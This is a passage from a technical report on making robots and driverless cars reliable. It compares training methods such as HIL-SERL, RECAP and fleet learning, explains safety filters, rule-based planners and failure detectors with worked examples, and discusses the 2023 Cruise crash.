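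Updating a policy also weakens the evidence from simulators. *Physical AI* points out that an updated policy may reach situations where nobody has compared the simulator with reality, so researchers have to check the simulator again even if the simulator hasn't changed.

### Substitutes for miles and trials

Counting injuries or crashes instead of deaths greatly reduces the distance needed. The same 100 cars could cover the 3.9 million miles for injuries in about two months, so fleet crash records can provide more evidence about injuries than about deaths. However, these counts may not predict deaths well, because driverless cars may not have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers do. A fleet could avoid many low-speed collisions and still have a rare fatal crash at high speed.

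Simulation can supply far more trials, if its results match reality. *Physical AI* describes a test of six versions of a robot's policy in which simulated success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 with real ones. For open-loop error, the correlation was only about 0.31. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites another policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot, then using the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results. This saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. Koopman's objection still applies, because a simulator contains only the situations that someone thought to include.

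For some robots, automating the real trials may be the better option. At one automated test station, AutoEval, a robot arm opened and closed a drawer about 850 times in 24 hours, and people intervened only three times. At that pace, the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to show 99.9 percent reliability would take about three and a half days, but they would show it only for that drawer in that room.

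## What training raises success from 90 percent towards 99.9?

Figure's robots finished 56 percent of their chores in unfamiliar homes, but a customer would want well over 90. Past a certain point, robots have often improved more by practising on real hardware and learning from their own failures than by training on more recordings of people doing the same chores.

### Why more of the same recordings stop helping

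In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot by imitation to flip an object in a pan. It succeeded 47 percent of the time after learning from 20 example trajectories and 46 percent after 200. The extra trajectories probably repeated what the first 20 had shown.

Skilled operators also tend to avoid situations where a policy fails. Suppose a laundry robot folds every towel correctly except the one in 50 with a corner tucked under. A hundred ordinary demonstrations will include about two such towels, or none if the operator straightens them first. An engineer who has watched the robot fail can tuck the corners under on purpose and record 100 demonstrations of how to fold those towels.

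Selecting training recordings carefully can matter more than having more of them. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* compared two policies for sorting parcels. The one trained without slow or failed recordings handled parcels 40 percent faster than the other, despite having a third less data. Figure deliberately kept recordings in which the operator recovered from a mishap they had not caused.

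Failures also get rarer as a robot improves. At 99.9 percent success and four minutes an attempt, one robot would have to run day and night for four weeks to collect ten failures.

### Practice with a person ready to take over

Luo and colleagues' method, HIL-SERL, made reinforcement learning on real robots fast enough to be practical for single tasks. It works as follows:

1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect images of the task finished and unfinished. A small network learns to tell them apart, usually with over 95 percent accuracy, and gives the reward: 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.
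2. The person records 20 to 30 example trajectories.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over briefly with a 3D mouse and then lets go.
4. The computer keeps the example trajectories and corrections in one store and the robot's practice, including the corrections, in another. It trains on equal amounts from each, so the few human examples keep a strong influence.
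5. The updated policy goes back to the robot while practice continues.

The training in step 4 relies on an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The computer repeatedly moves this estimate towards

*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action, and *γ* is slightly below 1. Value therefore spreads backwards from the finish. If *γ* is 0.97, a success 10 steps away is worth about 0.74 and one 20 steps away about 0.54, so the policy learns to prefer faster routes. The person should keep corrections short. If the person often steers the robot all the way to success, the estimates become too high and training can become unstable.

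Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation on 12 tasks, with 100 trials each. For ten of the tasks, they trained the imitation policies with a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over, using the same number of practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The table shows five of these ten tasks.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation (%) | Success, HIL-SERL (%) | Seconds per task, imitation | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
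|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26 | 100 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95 | 100 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 tasks, while imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7 percent. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure show only that a task's failure rate is probably below 3 percent. But the 1,200 trials together are strong evidence that the average failure rate across the tasks is below about 0.25 percent under these conditions.

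The corrections were essential on the harder tasks. With 200 example trajectories and no corrections, reinforcement learning still mastered the pan task, but it succeeded in only 48 percent of trials on the memory card and none on the dashboard panel. With neither corrections nor example trajectories, it failed every trial on all three tasks.

Maps of the gripper's positions during memory-card training suggest why the method works. The positions gradually formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot, as the policy learned to return to a good path from many places around it. Imitation with corrections produced a much less distinct funnel. In separate demonstrations, the robots picked up parts again after a researcher forced their grippers open, but Luo and colleagues did not count how often this succeeded.

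Each policy did one task at one bench, and the memory card usually started in the gripper.

### Rewards and corrections for a large model

Physical Intelligence applied similar ideas to a vision-language-action model (VLA) with billions of parameters, using a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). The robot attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes steps in to correct the robot. Each time step has a reward of −1, so slower attempts score worse, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty.

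A second network then learns to predict the reward still to come, *V*, from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, *V* is minus the number of steps remaining. The computer uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, or how much better things went than expected over the next *N* steps:

*A* = (reward over *N* steps) + *V*<sub>after</sub> − *V*<sub>before</sub>.

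Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps. If it predicts 40 more steps once the robot has taken 50, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot fumbles a sleeve during those 50 steps and the new prediction is 80, the advantage is −30.

The computer labels each action with the words "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise, then trains the VLA on all the actions. Human corrections always count as positive. During deployment, the robot always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress. This lets the model learn from bad attempts without copying them.

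Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items completed per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained only on recordings for the task. Success exceeded 90 percent on everything except varied laundry, which they measured with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

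For boxes, each round of practice used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, or up to 160 robot-hours if every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit. Output per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. If each round halved the failures, going from 90 percent success to 99.9 would take seven rounds, and later rounds would have fewer failures to learn from.

RECAP also worked against one specific mistake. A robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers started every attempt from a position that tended to cause this. After two rounds of 600 attempts without any corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97 percent of the time.

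Physical Intelligence ran the system for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home without interruption. These runs are better evidence than a short video that the system can keep working for long periods, but Amin and colleagues do not report how many drinks failed. Training still needed people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Their corrections mainly fixed large errors, because a person taking over disrupts the robot's motion, and even experts do it inconsistently.

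### Fleets that learn from their failures

A fleet can collect rare failures much faster than one robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots sharing one policy. After a failure, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments, typically keeping ten, and trains the policy on those more often. The policy learns to copy only successful actions.

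The fleet's policy started from human recordings and corrections, but needed no more of them during this stage. The final policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 percent of trials on five tasks, with 120 trials per task. Packing phones, a task with several stages, improved from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, or from 25 failures to 2. The trials used two robots that had not collected any training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines. During the 96-robot run, some part of the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of robot time to these breakdowns.

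Generalist AI, a robotics company, got similar success rates with much less data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports an average of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for the previous model, GEN-0. The averages match the results for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 without early training (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
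| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task because it had already trained on more than half a million hours of physical activity, recorded with devices that people wore. More recordings can help a lot when they are varied. The first two columns isolate the effect of early training on GEN-0, but the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 also involved reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model, and Generalist does not separate their effects.

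GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention, and folded 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts. A robot with a 99 percent success rate would fold 200 boxes in a row only about 13 percent of the time, and would almost never pack 1,800 blocks in a row. However, a run without intervention can include mistakes that the robot fixed itself, and a company can publish its best run. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99 percent and that others would need a higher success rate than that to be useful.

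### Finding the stage where an attempt breaks down

In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) train a robot policy near the boundary between recoverable mistakes and failures. Their method starts with 50 real example trajectories and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The policy then practises in 128 copies of a simulator built to match the real robot's workspace. Because the simulator has the exact position of every object, software can identify which stage went wrong, such as grasping, carrying or placing.

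A failed attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far it got. The stages it completed receive that score, and the stage where it failed receives 0. Training makes actions more likely if their score is above one half and less likely if it is below. A robot that drops a block just before placing it can therefore keep its good grasp and change how it carries the block. Continued training on the real recordings keeps the robot from losing basic skills.

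The researchers tested the method on a real arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and plugging in a connector. The unseen conditions had a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and randomised object positions. They compared the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Successes in 90 trials | Familiar conditions | Unseen conditions |
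|---|---|---|
| π0.5, failure-boundary training | 76 (84.4%) | 65 (72.2%) |
| π0.5, PPO | 73 | 61 |
| π0, failure-boundary training | 71 (78.9%) | 64 (71.1%) |
| π0, PPO | 70 | 59 |

In unseen conditions, Chen and colleagues' method beat PPO by only four or five trials in 90, which could easily be chance, though they emphasise that this lead was larger than in familiar ones. Both models still failed more than a quarter of these trials, so this training is no substitute for varied data. It is probably most useful where real failures would be expensive and an accurate simulator is available.

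### Measuring hours of work

Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* proposes two measures for robots that work continuously. If a robot completes *N* tasks in *T* seconds and needs *K* interventions, then

tasks per hour = 3,600 × *N* / *T*, and mean time between interventions = *T* / *K*.

In Tommoro's one-hour test, the robot completed 124 tasks and had about 26 interventions, counted whenever it exceeded the time limit for a task or an operator had to stop it. That is a success rate of 82.7 percent, at about 24 seconds per attempt. At that pace, 99 percent success would mean an intervention every 40 minutes, and 99.9 percent would mean one every 6 hours and 40 minutes, or roughly one per shift.

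Comparing robots requires both the time between interventions and the number of tasks completed per hour, because a faster robot has more chances to fail each hour. In simulation, Tommoro's model averaged 39.2 seconds between interventions and π0.5 averaged 30.5, a fairly small difference. But Tommoro's model completed 572.6 tasks per hour and π0.5 only 120.5, so Tommoro's model needed help about once every six completed tasks and π0.5 about once per task.

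Tommoro trained its model for continuous work by recording people repeating a task without resetting the scene, so each attempt began where the last one ended. The comparison models learned from these recordings too. Tommoro's model had also trained on unstructured recordings of people handling objects, which include many regrasps and small corrections. It also moved faster and replanned more often. These differences presumably explain its lead.

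Neither measure includes how long each intervention lasts. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reported 96.4 percent autonomy over a full shift at a customer's warehouse (Physical Intelligence, 2026). That could mean a 20-second intervention every nine minutes or a two-minute intervention about once an hour.

Ultra's operators correct the robots during work, and the corrections become training data for the next model. Weave, the laundry company, reports that interventions per load fell by 50 percent and repeated missed grasps by 42 percent when Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the early training of its general model.

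In October 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that its partners had run into very different problems, such as inside-out clothes and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop, but solved them in much the same way, by training a model, testing it and using its failures to choose what to record next. The robot maker Almond spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers used to build more robots. Some partners also had trouble with network connections, which more training of the policy won't fix, because the model ran on remote computers.

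### A reliable specialist or a general model?

Most of the highest success rates come from policies specialised for one task. HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, and RECAP and GEN-1 adapt a general model to one task at a time. There is good evidence that the gains carry over to other robots of the same type, and some evidence that they carry over to new places. There is much less evidence that practising one task makes a robot more reliable at another.

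In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks instead. Sixteen two-armed robots practised tasks such as restocking groceries and making tea, with occasional human corrections, and the shared policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent. The practice typically took a few hours, and the largest gains came on tasks lasting three to five minutes. This shows that one policy can improve at several tasks together, but the robots had practised all eight, so it doesn't show that the policy would be reliable at a new task.

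A robot that fails 5 percent of the time needs five times as many interventions as one that fails 1 percent of the time, so a warehouse that does one job all day should prefer the specialist. A specialist is also easier to update, since engineers retest only one task. A household with dozens of occasional chores can't justify 960 practice attempts for each one, and would benefit more from a general model that needs little extra training.

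Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, is a step in that direction. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes how the model attempts a task after a person has performed it once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of simple grippers. The objects are in new positions, and the model is not retrained. In another test, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush did the same with a banana. The demonstration mainly serves to specify the task, because the robot already has the basic skills from earlier training. The report gives no success rates, so one-shot learning is not yet an alternative to practice where a customer needs 99 percent success.

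## What can rules and filters added after the model fix?

Practice makes a robot more reliable by changing its policy. Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a rule, filter, check or restriction around it, called a post-processing patch. A patch usually needs no new recordings or training. It can stop a car from hitting a barrier, but only if the sensors have detected the barrier. It also can't teach a laundry robot to fold a tangled towel, which takes retraining.

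### Five kinds of patch

| Patch | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-optimisation | Adjusts the path that the policy produced | Moving a car's path further from a parked van |
| Selection | Scores several proposed paths and picks one | Preferring a slower path that leaves a cyclist more room |
| Safety filter or veto | Alters or blocks an action that breaks a limit | Slowing a robot arm as a person comes near |
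| Failure detection | Estimates whether an attempt is going wrong, then stops it or calls a person | Pausing a robot whose grip on a cup is slipping |
| Restriction | Limits where or when the system runs | Keeping a taxi out of heavy snow |

Many systems combine several of these measures. The simplest is to restrict the machine to a set operating domain, but this works only if the machine can tell where the domain's boundary is.

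### How a safety filter works

A safety filter changes the policy's chosen action only if that action would bring the machine too close to danger. Engineers first define a function *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a robot arm, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus a margin. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it could be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

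Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow down and 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs about 43 metres to stop. In general, for an obstacle at distance *d*,

*h* = *d* − *vT* − *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2*b*),

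where *v* is the speed, *T* the delay and *b* the braking rate.

The control barrier condition limits how fast *h* can fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from danger, *h* can fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state will therefore stay in one, as long as some action always meets the condition and the model of the machine and its surroundings is correct.

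For the car, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *u*(*T* + *v*/*b*), where *u* is the acceleration. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration allowed:

*u* ≤ (*αh* − *v*) / (*T* + *v*/*b*).

The filter then looks for the smallest change to the policy's action that meets the condition. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as an optimisation problem:

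minimise ½‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>, subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

A computer can solve this many times a second, and there is only one solution at each moment. When the only choice is how hard to brake, the filter keeps the policy's acceleration if it is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with the limit. The table shows the result for a policy that keeps driving at 20 metres per second, with *α* set to 1 per second.

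| Distance to obstacle (m) | *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Action after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36.7 | +4.3 | No change |
| 60 | 16.7 | −0.9 | Gentle braking |
| 50 | 6.7 | −3.5 | Firm braking |
| 43.3 | 0 | −5.2 | Hard braking |

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach partly for cars. Their method combines safety conditions with goals such as holding a set speed.

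Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to traffic. It turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. The minimum following distance is

*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*<sup>2</sup> + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)<sup>2</sup> / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>),

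where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*<sub>r</sub>, while the front car brakes as hard as *b*<sub>f</sub>. If both cars are doing 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 and braking rates of 6 and 8, the minimum distance is 22 metres. That would not be enough if the front car hit a wall and stopped dead, in which case the rear car would need 47 metres. The guarantee holds only for the worst case that the engineers assumed.

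### A correct filter with a wrong picture of the road

Now suppose a barrier closes the lane 60 metres ahead, but the perception software reports the lane as open for 200 metres. The filter calculates *h* as 156.7 metres instead of 16.7, so it lets the policy continue at 20 metres per second when the car should have started braking. If the software first detects the barrier at 30 metres, the car covers 10 of those metres before the brakes respond and hits the barrier at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour.

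The filter's mathematics is correct here, but its safety guarantee covers only the road that the software reported, which differed from the actual road. A stricter limit would not have helped much, because the software reported no obstacle to brake for.

A second sensor might help when the camera makes an error. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a forward-facing radar to set a speed limit that does not depend on the learned planner. The limit is the highest speed at which the car can stop 2 metres short of an obstacle, assuming a 0.4-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared. For an obstacle 30 metres away, it is about 13.5 metres per second. This protects the car from a camera error only if the radar detects the obstacle.

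### PDM-Closed, a planner made of rules

The best-known evidence for rules comes from nuPlan, a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recordings. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts. It works as follows:

1. It searches the map for a route and follows the centre of the lane.
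2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 paths, using five target speeds and three positions across the lane. An older car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration along each path.
4. It simulates four seconds of each path and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It picks the path with the highest score, but brakes hard if even that one leads to a predicted collision within two seconds.

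PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the other cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. On the same two tests, the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, and the car-following formula alone scored 77 and 76. A version of PDM-Closed that added a learned part for long-range forecasts won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

The test suited PDM-Closed in several ways. The simulator supplied a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so there were no perception errors. The scoring function in step 4 also closely resembles the benchmark's own. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but the scenarios rarely required it to.

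Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tested PDM-Closed on rarer situations in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* Their benchmark, interPlan, adds construction zones, jaywalkers, crashed cars and required lane changes to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored only 42, still the best result among the existing planners. It scored zero in the crashed-car scenarios because it stopped behind the wrecks instead of driving around them.

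PDM-Closed also depends heavily on its forecasts. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that its score fell from 92.8 to 41.1 without predictions of other road users, while perfect predictions raised it only to 93.8. Dauner and colleagues had found a much smaller drop, from 92 to 86, when they removed forecasting, so the two tests probably removed different things. According to both papers, simple forecasts are enough for most nuPlan scenes.

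PDM-Closed is no longer the best planner on nuPlan. The table shows scores that Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected in *Mosaic*.

| Planner | Type | Other cars replay recordings | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, then rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
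| FlowDrive* | Learned, then rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | Not given | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based planners, shared check | 95.6 | 94.2 |

Adding rules raised the scores of both Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, especially when the other cars reacted to the planner's car. FlowDrive*, the version with rules, also generates more varied paths than FlowDrive, so the rules may not account for all of its gain. GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 without rules after learning entirely from simulated driving against copies of itself, so a planner can reach a high score without a final rule-based stage.

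The simulated traffic may also favour rules. In the standard reactive test, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that PDM-Closed also uses. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with learned traffic that behaved more like recorded human drivers. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still led 90.6 to 88.5. Its advantage in difficult traffic therefore seems to have come partly from the artificial behaviour of the other cars.

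### What a rule-based stage adds to a learned planner

Le Large and colleagues separated the effect of vetoing paths from that of choosing between them. Their system, Mosaic, gets one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*. A shared check rejects any path predicted to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks from the rest. If the check rejects both paths, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

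In 1,118 scenarios, the two-planner system caused 40 collisions without the shared check and 16 with it. Each planner alone caused 25 with its original, weaker check. With the shared check, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 and FlowDrive* alone caused 15, so using two planners did not prevent any more collisions. It did improve the overall driving score. It also made emergency stops rare, because when the check rejected one path, the other was usually acceptable. Both paths failed in only 0.12 percent of time steps.

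No planner could have avoided ten of the 16 remaining collisions, because the scenario started in or just before a crash, or because objects appeared from nowhere. Four came from simple forecasts and noisy perception data, and in the other two the benchmark assigned fault to the wrong car. On this benchmark, the check had prevented most of the collisions that such a check could prevent.

Results are weaker when the rules have to rely on a model's own perception. Hu and colleagues tested their method on 220 simulated routes with VAD, a learned driving model that they did not retrain. Their software adjusts VAD's path to make more progress and keep away from other road users, then discards any version that comes within 5 centimetres of where it predicts another road user will be.

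| | VAD alone | VAD with the rule-based stage |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Share of route completed (%) | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| Successful routes (%) | 20.9 | 28.6 |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.2 | 5.6 |

These are clear improvements, but the car still failed on more than 70 percent of routes. Some of the gain came from getting the car moving. On one route, VAD alone never left its starting point, while the patched version finished. The extra stage also raised VAD's processing time from 132 milliseconds to 232, which is too slow for the 20 updates a second the test assumes.

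*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows more precisely which failures rules can fix. Look kept the perception part of the driving model UniAD and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of them scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner.

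That planner hit stationary cars in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. UniAD had detected many of these cars but its planner had driven into them anyway, which is the sort of mistake a rule can catch. There was no gain against cars that steered towards the test car, because UniAD did not predict that they would turn.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so better planning would have prevented the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the runs with perfect perception, so nobody knows how many of those crashes came from perception errors.

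### Failure detectors and their thresholds

Rules about distance don't help much when a robot is about to drop a cup or fold a towel the wrong way. Researchers therefore train detectors to estimate whether an attempt will fail while it is still under way. Agia developed two kinds of monitor that need no examples of failure. One detects inconsistencies between the policy's successive plans, and the other uses a vision-language model (VLM) to check whether the task is progressing.

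Another method, SAFE, uses the internal numbers that a vision-language-action model (VLA) computes before it outputs an action. A small network learns from past successes and failures to turn these numbers into a risk score *r*<sub>*t*</sub> at each time step *t*. The detector raises an alarm when

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> > *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *q*<sub>*α*</sub>.

Here *μ*<sub>*t*</sub> is a typical score at that point in a successful attempt, and *q*<sub>*α*</sub> is a margin that engineers set using a separate group of successful attempts. The number *α*, which is unrelated to the *α* in the safety filter, is the share of successful attempts that may trigger a false alarm. With *α* at 0.1 and 50 successful attempts, engineers would choose a margin that about 45 of them never exceed. This procedure, called conformal calibration, works for any pattern of scores, but only if future attempts resemble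 those used to set the margin.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, set the thresholds of the failure detector SAFE under ordinary conditions, then tested it with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. For their own version, SAFECAST, they also trained and calibrated the detector on attempts with some deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table. The results table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

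| Robot policy | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every case, but on the real robot running π0, both had lower F1 scores than a detector that predicts failure every time. Such a detector would be useless in practice because it would stop every attempt. Its F1 score is high here because the robot failed often, in about 58 percent of attempts judging by that score. Still, a detector that adds real information should beat it. Limited data may be partly to blame, since the researchers had only 14 successful π0 attempts under ordinary conditions to calibrate with.

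Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST may do worse with changes that were not in its training, and that it does not restore the statistical guarantee. The detector therefore has the same weakness as the policy it monitors: it can become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot most needs it.

### Needless stops and conflicting rules

If a robot fails at 50 of its 1,000 daily tasks, a detector that stops 10 percent of successful attempts would raise about 95 false alarms a day, nearly twice the number of real failures. Raising its alarm threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures.

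Driving checks involve the same trade-off. Hu and colleagues' software normally checks a path against only the most likely movement of each road user. When they also required it to avoid every movement with at least a 10 percent chance, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2 to 22.6 percent. In another test on 36 routes, they removed the part of the formula that rewards progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes also fell, from 22 to 15. Some of the drop in collisions came from cars that never reached the dangerous part of the route.

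Similarly, PDM-Closed brakes and stays where it is if every path it proposes breaks a rule, according to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025). Stopping may keep a taxi's passengers safe, but the taxi can then block an ambulance.

Safety filters can also leave a machine stuck. Suppose a robot is heading for a charging point directly behind a round pillar. The smallest change that prevents a collision is to stop moving towards the pillar, and the policy gives no sideways command, so the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes such unwanted resting points. Some are stable, meaning that a robot nudged slightly away will drift back. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also covers cases where the machine loops endlessly. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) reports that industry often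 avoids these filters because they might change how a machine behaves in normal operation.

Two rules can also contradict each other. An obstacle ahead may require a car to brake at 5 metres per second squared, while a rule that protects the driver close behind allows only 3. No action satisfies both, so engineers have to rank the rules or set a penalty for breaking each one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety resolves this case by making the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance.

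Some rules need exceptions. Hallgarten and colleagues turned off the penalty for driving against traffic in scenarios with an accident or an overtaking manoeuvre, because the car had to enter the oncoming lane to get past. Each exception needs its own conditions, and the car has to recognise when they apply. Koopman's objection to fixing failures one at a time therefore also applies to writing rules for rare situations one by one.

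### When the fallback does the harm

After a filter blocks an action or an alarm goes off, the machine still has to do something, and this fallback can itself be dangerous. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall over. A car that stops in its lane may be safe on a quiet street but in serious danger on a motorway.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

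Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. The fallback applied its rule correctly, but to a false description of the crash. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on.

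Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. State officials accused the company of not initially showing them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, it could have tested for millions of miles without finding the problem.

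The new rule probably fixes this particular failure. The software changes in Waymo's recalls were likewise meant to fix particular failures. But staying put is not always right either. A car that stops on a railway crossing after a collision should move, if nobody is underneath it. To choose the right fallback, the car must understand its situation, often just after it has misunderstood something.

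### The case for layers

Defenders of patches can reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Hu and colleagues note that supervising a controller with a separate safety layer is well established in control engineering. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips and an independent check misses 1 percent of those mistakes, only one trip in 100,000 has a dangerous mistake that goes uncaught. To match that by retraining alone, engineers would have to make the policy's dangerous mistakes 100 times rarer.

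That calculation depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that half of the policy's dangerous mistakes come from perception errors, and that the check uses the same perception data and misses all of those. The rate of bad outcomes is then

0.0005 × 1 + 0.0005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

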